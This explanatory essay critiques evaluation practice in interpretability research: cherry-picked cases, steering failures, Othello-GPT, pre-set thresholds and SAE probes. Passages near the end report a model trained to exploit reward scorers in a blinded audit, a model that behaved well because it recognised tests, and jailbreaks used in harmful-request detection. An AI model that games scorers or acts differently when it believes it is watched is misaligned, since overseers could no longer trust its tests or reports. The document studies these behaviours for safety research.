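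Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations imply. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found little or no such effect. This counts against explaining the concept one neuron at a time, even for the neurons with the best scores. GPT-2 XL may still represent years, but with the concept spread over many neurons.

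### When steering backfires

A paper about steering may show a few completions that changed as intended, or report the average change over many inputs. Both can hide inputs on which steering failed. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each input separately for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most tested for a particular trait or opinion, such as believing that no humans are watching. The models were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion.

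For each dataset, the team took the model's average activation on answers with the trait and subtracted its average activation on answers without it. The difference is a *steering vector*, which they added to the model's activations at seven strengths, multiplying it by values from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured the margin by which the model preferred the answer with the trait. An input's *steerability* is the slope of the line that best fits these margins, so a steerability of 2 means that each additional unit of steering raises the margin by about 2. A negative slope means steering pushed the model away from the trait it was supposed to encourage.

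Every dataset had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets nearly half the inputs did. An average can easily hide this. If steering has a slope of 2 on 55 inputs and −1 on the other 45, the average is 0.65, and a paper that reported only the average would conclude that steering works.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The team had balanced the data so that the answer with the trait was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. In many datasets, steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and which one differed between datasets. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

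Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still worked when they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions usually remained easy to steer, but the effect was weaker on average. Vectors carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. That limits their value, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

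These results come from two older models answering multiple-choice questions, so the failure rates may differ for current models that write full answers. But the problem persists, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) starts from the same variation and looks for its causes in the models' activations. It is also easy to report results input by input. Tigges and colleagues, for example, gave the share of film reviews on which patching sentiment changed the verdict.

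### Behaviours that follow a simple rule

Selection can start before researchers run any experiment, when they decide which behaviour to explain. Redwood Research described its preferences in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, a public call for behaviours of GPT-2 small, which it posted before the paper on indirect objects came out. An ideal task had three properties:

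- It occurs in the model's training text, preferably in a form that a simple search pattern can find.
- A simple rule gives the answer, preferably one that a short computer program can apply.
- GPT-2 small follows the rule, at least to the extent that its outputs correlate with the right answers.

The two best examples were acronym completion and induction. In acronym completion, GPT-2 small continues "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". The rule is to join the first letters of the capitalised words and close the bracket. In induction, the model might complete "Tchaikovsky" when the name appears a second time. The indirect-object task was less ideal because instances of it are hard to find by searching the training text.

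These criteria make sense for a team that wants to develop its methods. If researchers already know a rule that gives the right answers, they can tell whether a proposed circuit could produce those answers. A small model also takes fewer resources to study. But if researchers look only for behaviours with a simple rule, they learn little about how much of the model works that way when they find a circuit that implements one.

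The bias has probably spread to later work, because researchers often test new methods on circuits that others have published. For example, the four circuits from trained networks that Shi and colleagues tested all perform tasks whose rule can be stated in a sentence. A method that does well on them may do worse on behaviours that nobody can summarise, such as judging whether an argument is convincing.

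Selection does not weaken bad results in the same way, and can make them stronger evidence of a problem. Two of Shi and colleagues' four circuits failed all three strict tests, although researchers had chosen behaviours that should be among the easiest to explain. The explanations that Huang and colleagues tested had many errors even though they came from the top 0.6%.

### A success rate of about a quarter

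Few researchers report how many cases they tried, but Lindsey and colleagues do in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which includes the example about the capital of Texas. The study is based on *attribution graphs*, diagrams of the steps by which a model's features lead to its output. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and they warn that the published examples are successes and a biased sample.

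The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried and what they found satisfying. They say the rate is hard to quantify, and that even when they succeed, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

How often the method succeeded affects how readers should interpret the examples. In one example, Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They concluded that Haiku had planned the rhyme. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

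To keep selection out of the experiments themselves, Lindsey and colleagues also tried to run the interventions only after they had chosen the cases, and they labelled the features before measuring the effects. So although the graphs they selected may be unusually clear, they did not select them because the interventions had succeeded.

### What a well-chosen case can prove

The main defence of such work is that a single case can prove that something exists. One sound example of planning in Haiku refutes the claim that language models always choose each word with no plan for the words that follow, however many attempts to find such examples failed. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs.

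In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make a broader argument for studying a few cases closely. They compare their work on image classifiers to the first use of microscopes in biology, which revealed cells and led to a new field. When the paper appeared, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in these networks had understandable meanings. Olah and colleagues hoped that carefully examining a few neurons would help settle this. They stated their general claims strongly but labelled them as speculative, and they note that Theodor Schwann did the same for cells in 1839. Two of his three claims have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

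The team mainly studied *curve detectors*, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. The images that activated these neurons most strongly were only one of seven kinds of evidence for them. The team also looked at images that activated the neurons moderately, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to check that one neuron stopped responding as the next one started. They worked out from the network's weights how the neurons detected curves, and checked that later neurons used the output as expected. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

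A young science may have no better way to start than by studying hand-picked examples. Researchers have to recognise something before they can count how often it occurs, and they learn to recognise it from clear cases. Biologists, similarly, can describe a new species before anyone has surveyed the whole forest. Random sampling at this stage would mostly produce failures that nobody knew how to interpret. Close study can also turn up things researchers did not expect, such as the neurons Olah and colleagues found that detect fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other.

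This defence is sound, but it covers only some of the claims that people make from chosen cases.

| Claim | Can chosen cases support it? |
| --- | --- |
| Haiku planned the rhyme in this poem | Yes, if the experiments on this poem are sound |
| Language models can plan ahead | Yes, one sound case is enough |
| Haiku usually plans its rhymes | No, that requires a random sample of poems |
| Attribution graphs explain most prompts | No, that requires a count of all the prompts tried |
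| The method found no deception, so there is none | No, that requires knowing how often the method misses deception |

Even an existence proof needs more than a clear pattern, as neuron 221 showed. Leavitt and Morcos argue that such a proof is usually a weak result unless there was strong evidence that the thing didn't exist. Curve detectors were informative partly because many researchers doubted that meaningful neurons existed, but finding another neuron with an obvious label would add little today.

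Olah and colleagues write that neurons, or other directions, are typically understandable, which is a stronger claim than that some are. They base this on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. They also discuss a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and call such neurons a major challenge. But a claim about the typical neuron is about frequency, so the best evidence would be the share of a random sample of neurons that passed a fixed test.

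Lindsey and colleagues are careful about the last claim in the table, which is the most important for safety. They say there is a significant chance that their method would miss computation relevant to safety, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

### Random samples and reported failures

The most detailed proposal for reducing selection comes from genomics, where researchers train networks on DNA and then use interpretability methods to learn biology from them. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, surveyed 3,575 genomics papers that mention such methods. Of these, 86% used only one method, and most showed one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology. They typically did not report whether other cases had been examined. Nearly half relied on judging the results by eye, and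 under 3% tested them in laboratory experiments. A language model extracted these figures, and one of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with it 98% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then ran their own test. They trained three models to predict where five proteins bind to DNA, and used five methods to highlight the parts of the DNA that drove each prediction. Experiments had already established the true binding sites in tens of thousands of the DNA sequences. For one protein with a long and distinctive site, the highlighted region typically overlapped the true site by more than half. For two others, the overlap was close to zero on most sequences. The team could still find an example in which the highlighted region matched the true site precisely, the kind of example that papers often show.

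The low overlap may come from the model rather than the explanation methods. The two proteins with the worst results bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model could predict binding from this mix without using the binding site. A faithful explanation of such a model would highlight DNA outside the site. In either case, a biologist who trusted the highlighted region would be misled, and a few chosen examples would not reveal the problem.

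To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues propose guidelines modelled on clinical trials, in which doctors have to report harmful side effects as well as successes. The guidelines have three levels:

- *Low effort*, which they consider mandatory: use at least three different methods, compare them with random explanations, decide how to score the results before looking at them, and report the distribution of scores over all test cases. If a paper shows individual examples, it should say how the researchers chose them and how typical they are.
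- *Moderate effort*: check that removing the highlighted parts affects the prediction more than removing random parts, and repeat the analysis on different kinds of input.
- *High effort*: choose cases for laboratory experiments by random sampling across the full range of scores, register them in advance, and report every result, including failures.

Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random explanations. They also argue that laboratory experiments cannot replace the cheaper checks. A team that tests only its most confident explanations in the laboratory learns very little about its failures.

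Much of this would carry over to language models, although they have no equivalent of the database of binding sites. The requirement to use several methods is the hardest to transfer, because two methods may disagree simply by measuring different things, and any agreement could come from a shared flaw. Random sampling transfers more easily. Researchers could draw neurons at random from a layer and test each label on texts from the whole range of activations. When they steer a model, they could report the share of inputs for which the output moved the wrong way. To choose behaviours to study, they could pick words at random from ordinary text and try to explain how the model predicted each one, even when no simple rule seems to apply.

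More attempts also give a more precise estimate of the success rate. If a method succeeds on 5 of 20 randomly chosen prompts, the observed rate is 25%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. With 25 successes out of 100, it runs from about 17% to 35%. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, one or two hours per prompt is usually enough to get the overall picture from a graph. At that rate, 100 prompts would take one person about three to five weeks, before any follow-up experiments.

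## Did the explanation predict anything its authors did not already know?

An explanation can fit every experiment its authors ran only because they adjusted it until it did. Suppose researchers use an explanation to predict whether each of eight interventions will raise or lower a model's score. If the explanation is no better than guessing, it has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. But if the researchers see the results first and can choose among 1,000 equally worthless variants, about four will fit perfectly. Each of those four still has only a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight new interventions right, so a second round would probably rule out all four.

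A *novel prediction* follows from an explanation, was unknown when researchers formed that explanation, and is tested afterwards. Fitting an explanation to results already known is called *accommodation*. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares accommodation to a model's score on its training data, and novel prediction to its score on unseen data. In its example of a novel prediction, Einstein used general relativity to calculate how much the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight, which nobody had observed, and Arthur Eddington found the predicted amount during an eclipse in 1919.

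Explaining a result that was already known can still be good evidence for a theory. General relativity also explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and this counted strongly in its favour because the theory had no adjustable part that Einstein could have set to match the drift. Predicting a result before seeing it matters mainly because it limits how far researchers can adjust an explanation to fit, and interpretability researchers usually have a lot of freedom to do this.

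### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted a principled way to choose between rival explanations, such as the two accounts of group multiplication. Their *Explanatory Virtues Framework* draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The framework considers only mechanistic explanations, which must concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, give an unbroken chain of causes and make claims that a test could refute. In comparing these explanations, it gives most weight to three virtues.

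The first is *fruitfulness*, or success at novel prediction. If *E* is the explanation, the framework defines

accuracy = *P*(data used to form *E* | *E*)  and  fruitfulness = *P*(later data | *E*)

The second is simplicity. The third, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being *hard to vary*. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spends part of each year in the underworld. This implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, because Australia has summer while Greece has winter. The myth is also easy to vary, because a storyteller could swap in other gods and other griefs without changing any prediction. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because every detail contributes to its predictions, including the reversed seasons in the south. In the framework, an explanation is hard to vary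 if no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess current methods. They argue that SAE explanations are often too easy to vary, because some latents can change with little effect on the model's output and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit explanations are better at identifying causes but rarely connect with one another. The framework measures such connections by *co-explanation*, which is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares the probability that an explanation gives to several results occurring together with the probability they would have together if they were independent. If an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 1/2 and implies that they occur together or not at all, the pair has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, which is one bit of co-explanation. An explanation of a head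 used in several tasks could provide co-explanation by predicting that ablating the head will worsen performance on all of them, but most circuit papers explain one task at a time.

Using their framework, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find that the field has few general laws and no agreed measure of simplicity. They worry that cataloguing a model's features could become like naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

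The formulas are hard to apply because interpretability explanations seldom include probabilities. For example, "These heads copy the name" doesn't specify how likely any particular result is. The framework's grading rubric is more practical. A method gets the top grade for fruitfulness if it rewards explanations whose predictions hold even on cases chosen to break them, a middle grade if the new cases are of the same kind as the old ones, and the bottom grade if it has no separate test data.

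### Othello-GPT

One of the clearest examples of a successful prediction in interpretability concerns the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of opposing discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board.

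The model's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation does not explain this, because a version trained without games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%. So the team looked for a record of the board in the model's activations, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which read a property off directions in the activations, always had error rates of at least 20%, only slightly better than linear probes on a random network. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, got down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a random network.

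The team then changed the activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have reached it. This was good evidence that Othello-GPT used a representation of the board, and suggested that the representation was non-linear.

That would have been a problem for much of interpretability research, which relies on the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Neel Nanda wrote that either the model represented the board non-linearly, or it represented something simpler along directions and the non-linear probe computed the colours from that. He leaned towards the second possibility but thought the intervention results were moderate evidence for the first. He also reports, second-hand, that Chris Olah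 had registered a prediction in favour of the second in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study and expected the first.

Nanda found the simpler terms by looking at individual neurons. One neuron seemed to respond when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colours were reversed on even-numbered moves. This makes sense if the model, which predicts moves for both players, records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

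The idea also explains why the first linear probes failed. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = *m* × *t*

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them. Since black and white take turns, *m* alone points to black about as often as to white. A linear probe could therefore tell which squares were empty but would have to guess the colours of the rest. About half the squares are occupied at a typical point in a game, so it would be wrong on about a quarter of them, which is close to the observed error.

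Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on the original model.

| Probe | What it classifies | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

If these directions are what the model uses, adding one of them to the activations should be enough to change a disc's owner. The team tested this on 1,000 positions. They took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the wrong and missing moves. Without an intervention, the model averaged 2.72 errors. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, about as good as the original study's much more complicated method, which averaged 0.12. Erasing a disc, which the original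 study had not tried, left an average of 0.02 errors.

They also tested a prediction against the model's weights. A square is empty if nobody has played there, so the "empty" direction that the probe had learned from games should point away from what the first layer's attention heads write when someone plays on that square. They calculated what the heads write separately, from the weights. The average cosine similarity between the two was −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

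### A prediction that failed

Another prediction failed. If the model works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves. This usually held early in the game, but from about the halfway point the model sometimes computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common towards the end.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model had not stopped using it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge such revisions with a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. An added hypothesis is ad hoc if it explains the awkward result but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives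 any reason to believe it. This revision passes because the rules of Othello give a reason to expect shortcuts late in the game. But it only accommodates a known result until someone finds the simpler methods and tests them.

The claim that the model represents the board linearly in some terms is much easier to confirm than to refute, because if "mine" and "yours" had failed, researchers could have kept trying other terms indefinitely. The experiments could have refuted only the more specific claim that the model tracks whose disc is on each square. The result supports the general claim that models represent concepts as directions, but one success in a toy model cannot show how often that holds.

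Other researchers have since reported related results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found evidence of a linear representation of the board and showed that changing it at certain layers influenced the predicted moves. In deeper models, the representation generally grew stronger in later layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reported evidence it describes as more direct that they learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the two-step account, board first and moves second, as established, though the late-game result shows that the account is incomplete.

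### Numerical bars set in advance

Nanda's investigation was exploratory, and he could have stopped or changed the question at any time. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried to remove this freedom by setting four numerical thresholds before the analysis. McCann studied a two-layer language model with about 104,000 parameters that reads sequences of brackets, tracks how deeply they are nested and outputs whether they match.

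The explanation was a specification, a version of the network with a role assigned to each part. McCann tested it on the original network and then on four networks that had the same input and output weights but were trained from other random seeds.

| What the explanation has to match | Bar | Original network | Retrained networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's answers (KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three pass, one fails |
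| The weights (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| The effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| The effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

The three passes on the original network look impressive but mean almost nothing, as McCann acknowledges. The weights match perfectly because the specification consists of the network's own weights. The correlations are high for a mathematical reason. McCann predicted each effect using *integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from the component's ablated value *a* to its normal value *b*. By basic calculus,

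∫₀¹ (d/d*s*) *f*(*a* + *s*(*b* − *a*)) d*s* = *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*)

The right-hand side is the effect of ablation, so the "prediction" is the same quantity calculated another way. The explanation failed the first test, which was the only real test on the original network.

McCann originally planned to use a prediction based on a single gradient, which would have taken less compute. Its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks, so it would have missed the threshold every time, whereas its replacement was guaranteed to pass. McCann also replaced the planned specification, which was to be compiled from a short program, and cut the sample from 100 million to 10 million. The paper discloses these changes, and readers can judge them by comparing them with the plan. But setting a threshold in advance offers little protection if researchers can change what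 they measure against it.

The bars did make the failures on the retrained networks hard to explain away. McCann then hypothesized that networks trained from different seeds represent much the same things, but along rotated directions. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their average would have. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two networks, the SAE worked. This held for the bracket networks and for nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, where the SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variation.

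That is weaker evidence than it sounds. On the bracket network, the SAE also reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. A rotation that only matched those correlations might restore most of the score if the two networks shared no features. A more specific test compared when each latent was active in different Pythia models. Rotation raised the average correlation from close to zero to only 0.25 to 0.44.

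Fixed thresholds have a drawback even when researchers keep to them, because researchers have to choose them before knowing what a meaningful difference looks like. McCann built a decoy by damaging the original network's output for nesting depth. On the test of answers, the decoy scored nearly 1,000 times worse than the real network. Both failed the threshold, although the real network missed it narrowly and the decoy was badly broken. Researchers also couldn't have set a useful threshold for "mine" and "yours" before thinking of those categories.

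### A behavioural test chosen afterwards

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lets researchers choose a test after they have explored. The team advises people to follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective task that their insight should help with. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, they should usually drop the project. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention.

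The main restriction is that researchers should not state the result purely in interpretability's own concepts. For example, they might claim that an SAE latent represents a model's awareness of being tested, because the latent has causal effects and its top examples seem to fit. DeepMind's team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail people more often. Someone who doubts that latents mean anything can still measure how often the model attempts blackmail.

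Two students the team supervised were studying why models make up facts when they found latents that were active on names the model knew facts about, and others that were active on names it didn't know. They then tested whether steering with these latents changed the model's answers, and it did. Steering could make the model invent facts instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to simple questions. The claim that a single direction controls refusal led to a similar prediction, that removing the direction would make a model comply with harmful requests.

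This standard guards against explanations that hold together only because each interpretability concept supports the next. It does less to prevent selective reporting, since a team can meet it by trying ten behavioural tests and publishing only the one that worked. Researchers can reduce this problem if, after exploring freely, they write down the test and the expected result before running it, and report how many tests they tried. McCann's bars show that they should also check whether a wrong explanation could pass the test.

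The team gives an example from work at Anthropic of how to adjust a method while keeping its result informative. Researchers were trying to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, to see whether it would then behave worse. They could reasonably adjust the steering until it suppressed that awareness. But if they had adjusted it to produce as much bad behaviour as possible, they would have learned little about the model from the amount they found.

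A prediction can also be useful when it fails. DeepMind's team expected probes built from a few SAE latents to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, because their parts were easier to interpret. The prediction was mostly wrong, which contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. Months of work to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately had not shown whether they were worth pursuing, because nobody had said what level of accuracy would count for or against them.

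### Blinded audits

Even an honest researcher may recognise a pattern more easily after learning the answer. In a blinded audit, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can then check the second group's answer, which is rarely possible with an ordinary language model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an audit of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high ratings from the automated scorers used in training, even by exploiting the scorers' mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find the goal.

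DeepMind's team cites the exercise as a good test of understanding and as evidence that SAEs can help extract a hidden goal. But the result does not show that looking inside the model was necessary. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and Marks and colleagues had planted the goal partly by training the model on invented documents about the scorers' mistakes. Anyone who searched the training data for unusual themes might have found those documents and guessed the goal. To tell whether the weights or the data explain the teams' success, researchers would need to give some teams only the weights and others only the data. Because the restricted group had only one team, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

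Searching the training data is a good way to audit a model if it works, and a company that trained a model has the data. It would probably work less well on a goal that nobody had planted, which might emerge from rewards spread over millions of examples, none of which describes it. Planted flaws may also leave unusually clear traces in the activations, because a short, narrow round of training produced them. DeepMind's team has a related concern, that researchers who use deliberately flawed models can end up studying quirks that do not carry over to ordinary ones. The team still considers such models useful for testing methods, provided there is a convincing link to the real problem.

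Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This problem was more realistic than a planted goal, but the explanation was harder to verify because researchers had no known answer to check it against. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, so some of the 8% might have come from the intervention rather than from misaligned behaviour that test awareness had been masking.

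Lee and colleagues describe a use of prediction that could avoid both problems. Researchers would study a model's internals on ordinary inputs and predict which other inputs will make it fail, before anyone has tried them. Nobody has to plant the failure, and running the model on those inputs would show whether the prediction was right. Some of a capable model's failures are easy to guess, so it would help to have another team choose inputs without looking inside the model. The method works only for failures that people can recognise in the output, so it would not reveal a goal that the model conceals on every input the researchers try.

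### The global workspace

According to the long-standing *global neuronal workspace* theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised circuits, outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many circuits can use it and the person can report it. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which claims to have found something similar in Claude.

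The researchers used a tool called the *Jacobian lens* to identify the *J-space*, a set of representations in the model's middle layers whose contents the model can put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-space to the thoughts people have access to. We can describe these thoughts, control them and use them to reason deliberately, while circuits we are unaware of adjust our posture and breathing.

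Global workspace theory is decades older than Claude, so nobody fitted it to Claude's activations. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the theory inspired much of the work. The researchers could therefore test expectations drawn from the theory, although they still had to decide what would count as a workspace in a language model.

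Some of the matches are more informative than others. The riskier prediction is that representations in the J-space, unlike most others, serve many different purposes and matter mainly for deliberate reasoning. It is not much of a prediction that the J-space is reportable, because the researchers were looking for representations that the model could verbalise. It is also unsurprising that many parts of the model can read the J-space, since later layers receive whatever the earlier ones add.

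The experiments support this. Once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked Claude's use of the J-space, it could still converse normally, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost its more advanced abilities. The J-space had these effects even though its contents were smaller in magnitude than other representations.

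This split between what Claude lost and what it kept is much more specific than a general drop in performance. But difficult tasks may be the first to fail after almost any damage. The case for a workspace therefore depends on whether Claude loses different abilities when researchers remove other representations with a similar effect on overall performance. The case would be stronger still if Claude failed some easy tasks that need the workspace but could still do some hard tasks that don't.

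Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June. The paper was still changing then, partly in response to their questions, and the commentary marks its passages about findings made after its first draft. This record is unusually useful because researchers can't have chosen a question for its answer when critics asked it before anyone had the result. However, Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory, so they are better placed to judge whether the comparison is accurate than whether another theory would fit equally well.

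Hugging Face's *J-Space*, written by an outside reader, explains the Jacobian lens and reproduces a small example on an openly available model. It concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The experiments concern which information the model can report and use, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether any experience accompanies it.

Outside researchers could test the workspace claim more severely on open models that Anthropic did not study. Before running any experiments, they would list the tasks that each model should fail without its J-space and the tasks it should still be able to do, including some pairs of equally difficult tasks with one from each list.

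## Does the result help with a real task better than simpler methods do?

A company that wants to know when people ask its chatbot for help with a crime could look for signs of harmful intent in the model's activations, train an ordinary text classifier, or have another language model read the conversation. It should use whichever method catches the most harmful requests for the money, even if researchers' findings about the activations are all correct.

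Stephen Casper, a longstanding critic of how the field evaluates its work, recommends judging interpretability as an engineer would, by whether an interpretation is useful. Suppose the image that most strongly activates a neuron in an image classifier looks like a dog. Calling it a dog neuron on that basis treats a hypothesis as a conclusion, and finding that it responds to photographs of dogs is only slightly better evidence. Casper becomes interested when ablating the neuron changes the network's behavior in the way the label implies.

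He also wants benchmarks built on tasks that people need done. He and his colleagues trained an image classifier to contain 12 *trojans*, hidden triggers that make it give a wrong answer. They then measured how often nine interpretability methods helped people pick the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Because a trigger may not appear in any dataset, people can't rely on finding it among the network's known mistakes. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, and they did best when all nine were combined.

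### Name the goal and try the simplest method first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a similar standard in December 2025, and credited Casper, among others, with doing so earlier. The team's overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, to go well. Researchers choose a *North Star*, a more specific goal that would bring this outcome closer. Because they can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, they then choose a proxy task to attempt on today's models.

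| North Star | Proxy task |
| --- | --- |
| Stop future models from acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it |
| Detect deception by future models | Detect lies in natural settings, such as a model's answer when someone asks whether it faked its tests |
| Control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove | Train on data where every example has such a cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

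The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the North Star. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and still miss strategic deception. A researcher who can foresee this should pick another proxy.

Once they have a proxy, researchers should first try the simplest methods that might work. These include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing, steering and *prefilling*, where researchers write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The team calls this approach *method minimalism*. Researchers can use more complicated methods if the simple ones fail, but each layer of complexity adds settings to choose and makes bugs harder to find, and companies are unlikely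 to run a complicated method on their largest models. Which methods count as simple depends on the researcher's situation. Someone who already has the tools to draw attribution graphs should treat the graphs as a standard method.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The team's main example is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Training an SAE means minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

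where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ sets the penalty for using more latents. Researchers compared SAEs by how small they could make the error for a given number of active latents. Nobody expected a perfect reconstruction and, as mentioned earlier, nobody had said what level of error would be good enough. If an SAE fails to reproduce 15% of the variation in the activations, the missing part might be noise, or it might include whatever tells the model that a request is harmful. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so at least some of it matters.

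Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, therefore looked for a task that people could score without referring to interpretability. In 2025, they reported work on detecting harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. This tested their prediction, mentioned earlier, that probes built from a few latents would do better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data because it uses the whole activation, and a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to do so.

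The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones paired harmful text with a harmless instruction, such as counting the words in it. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions, such as finding synonyms.

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, they fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the SAE was supposed to help. Training the SAEs further on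 chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the activations themselves. The table shows how much this lowered the probes' performance.

| Prompts | Original SAE | SAE with further training on chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
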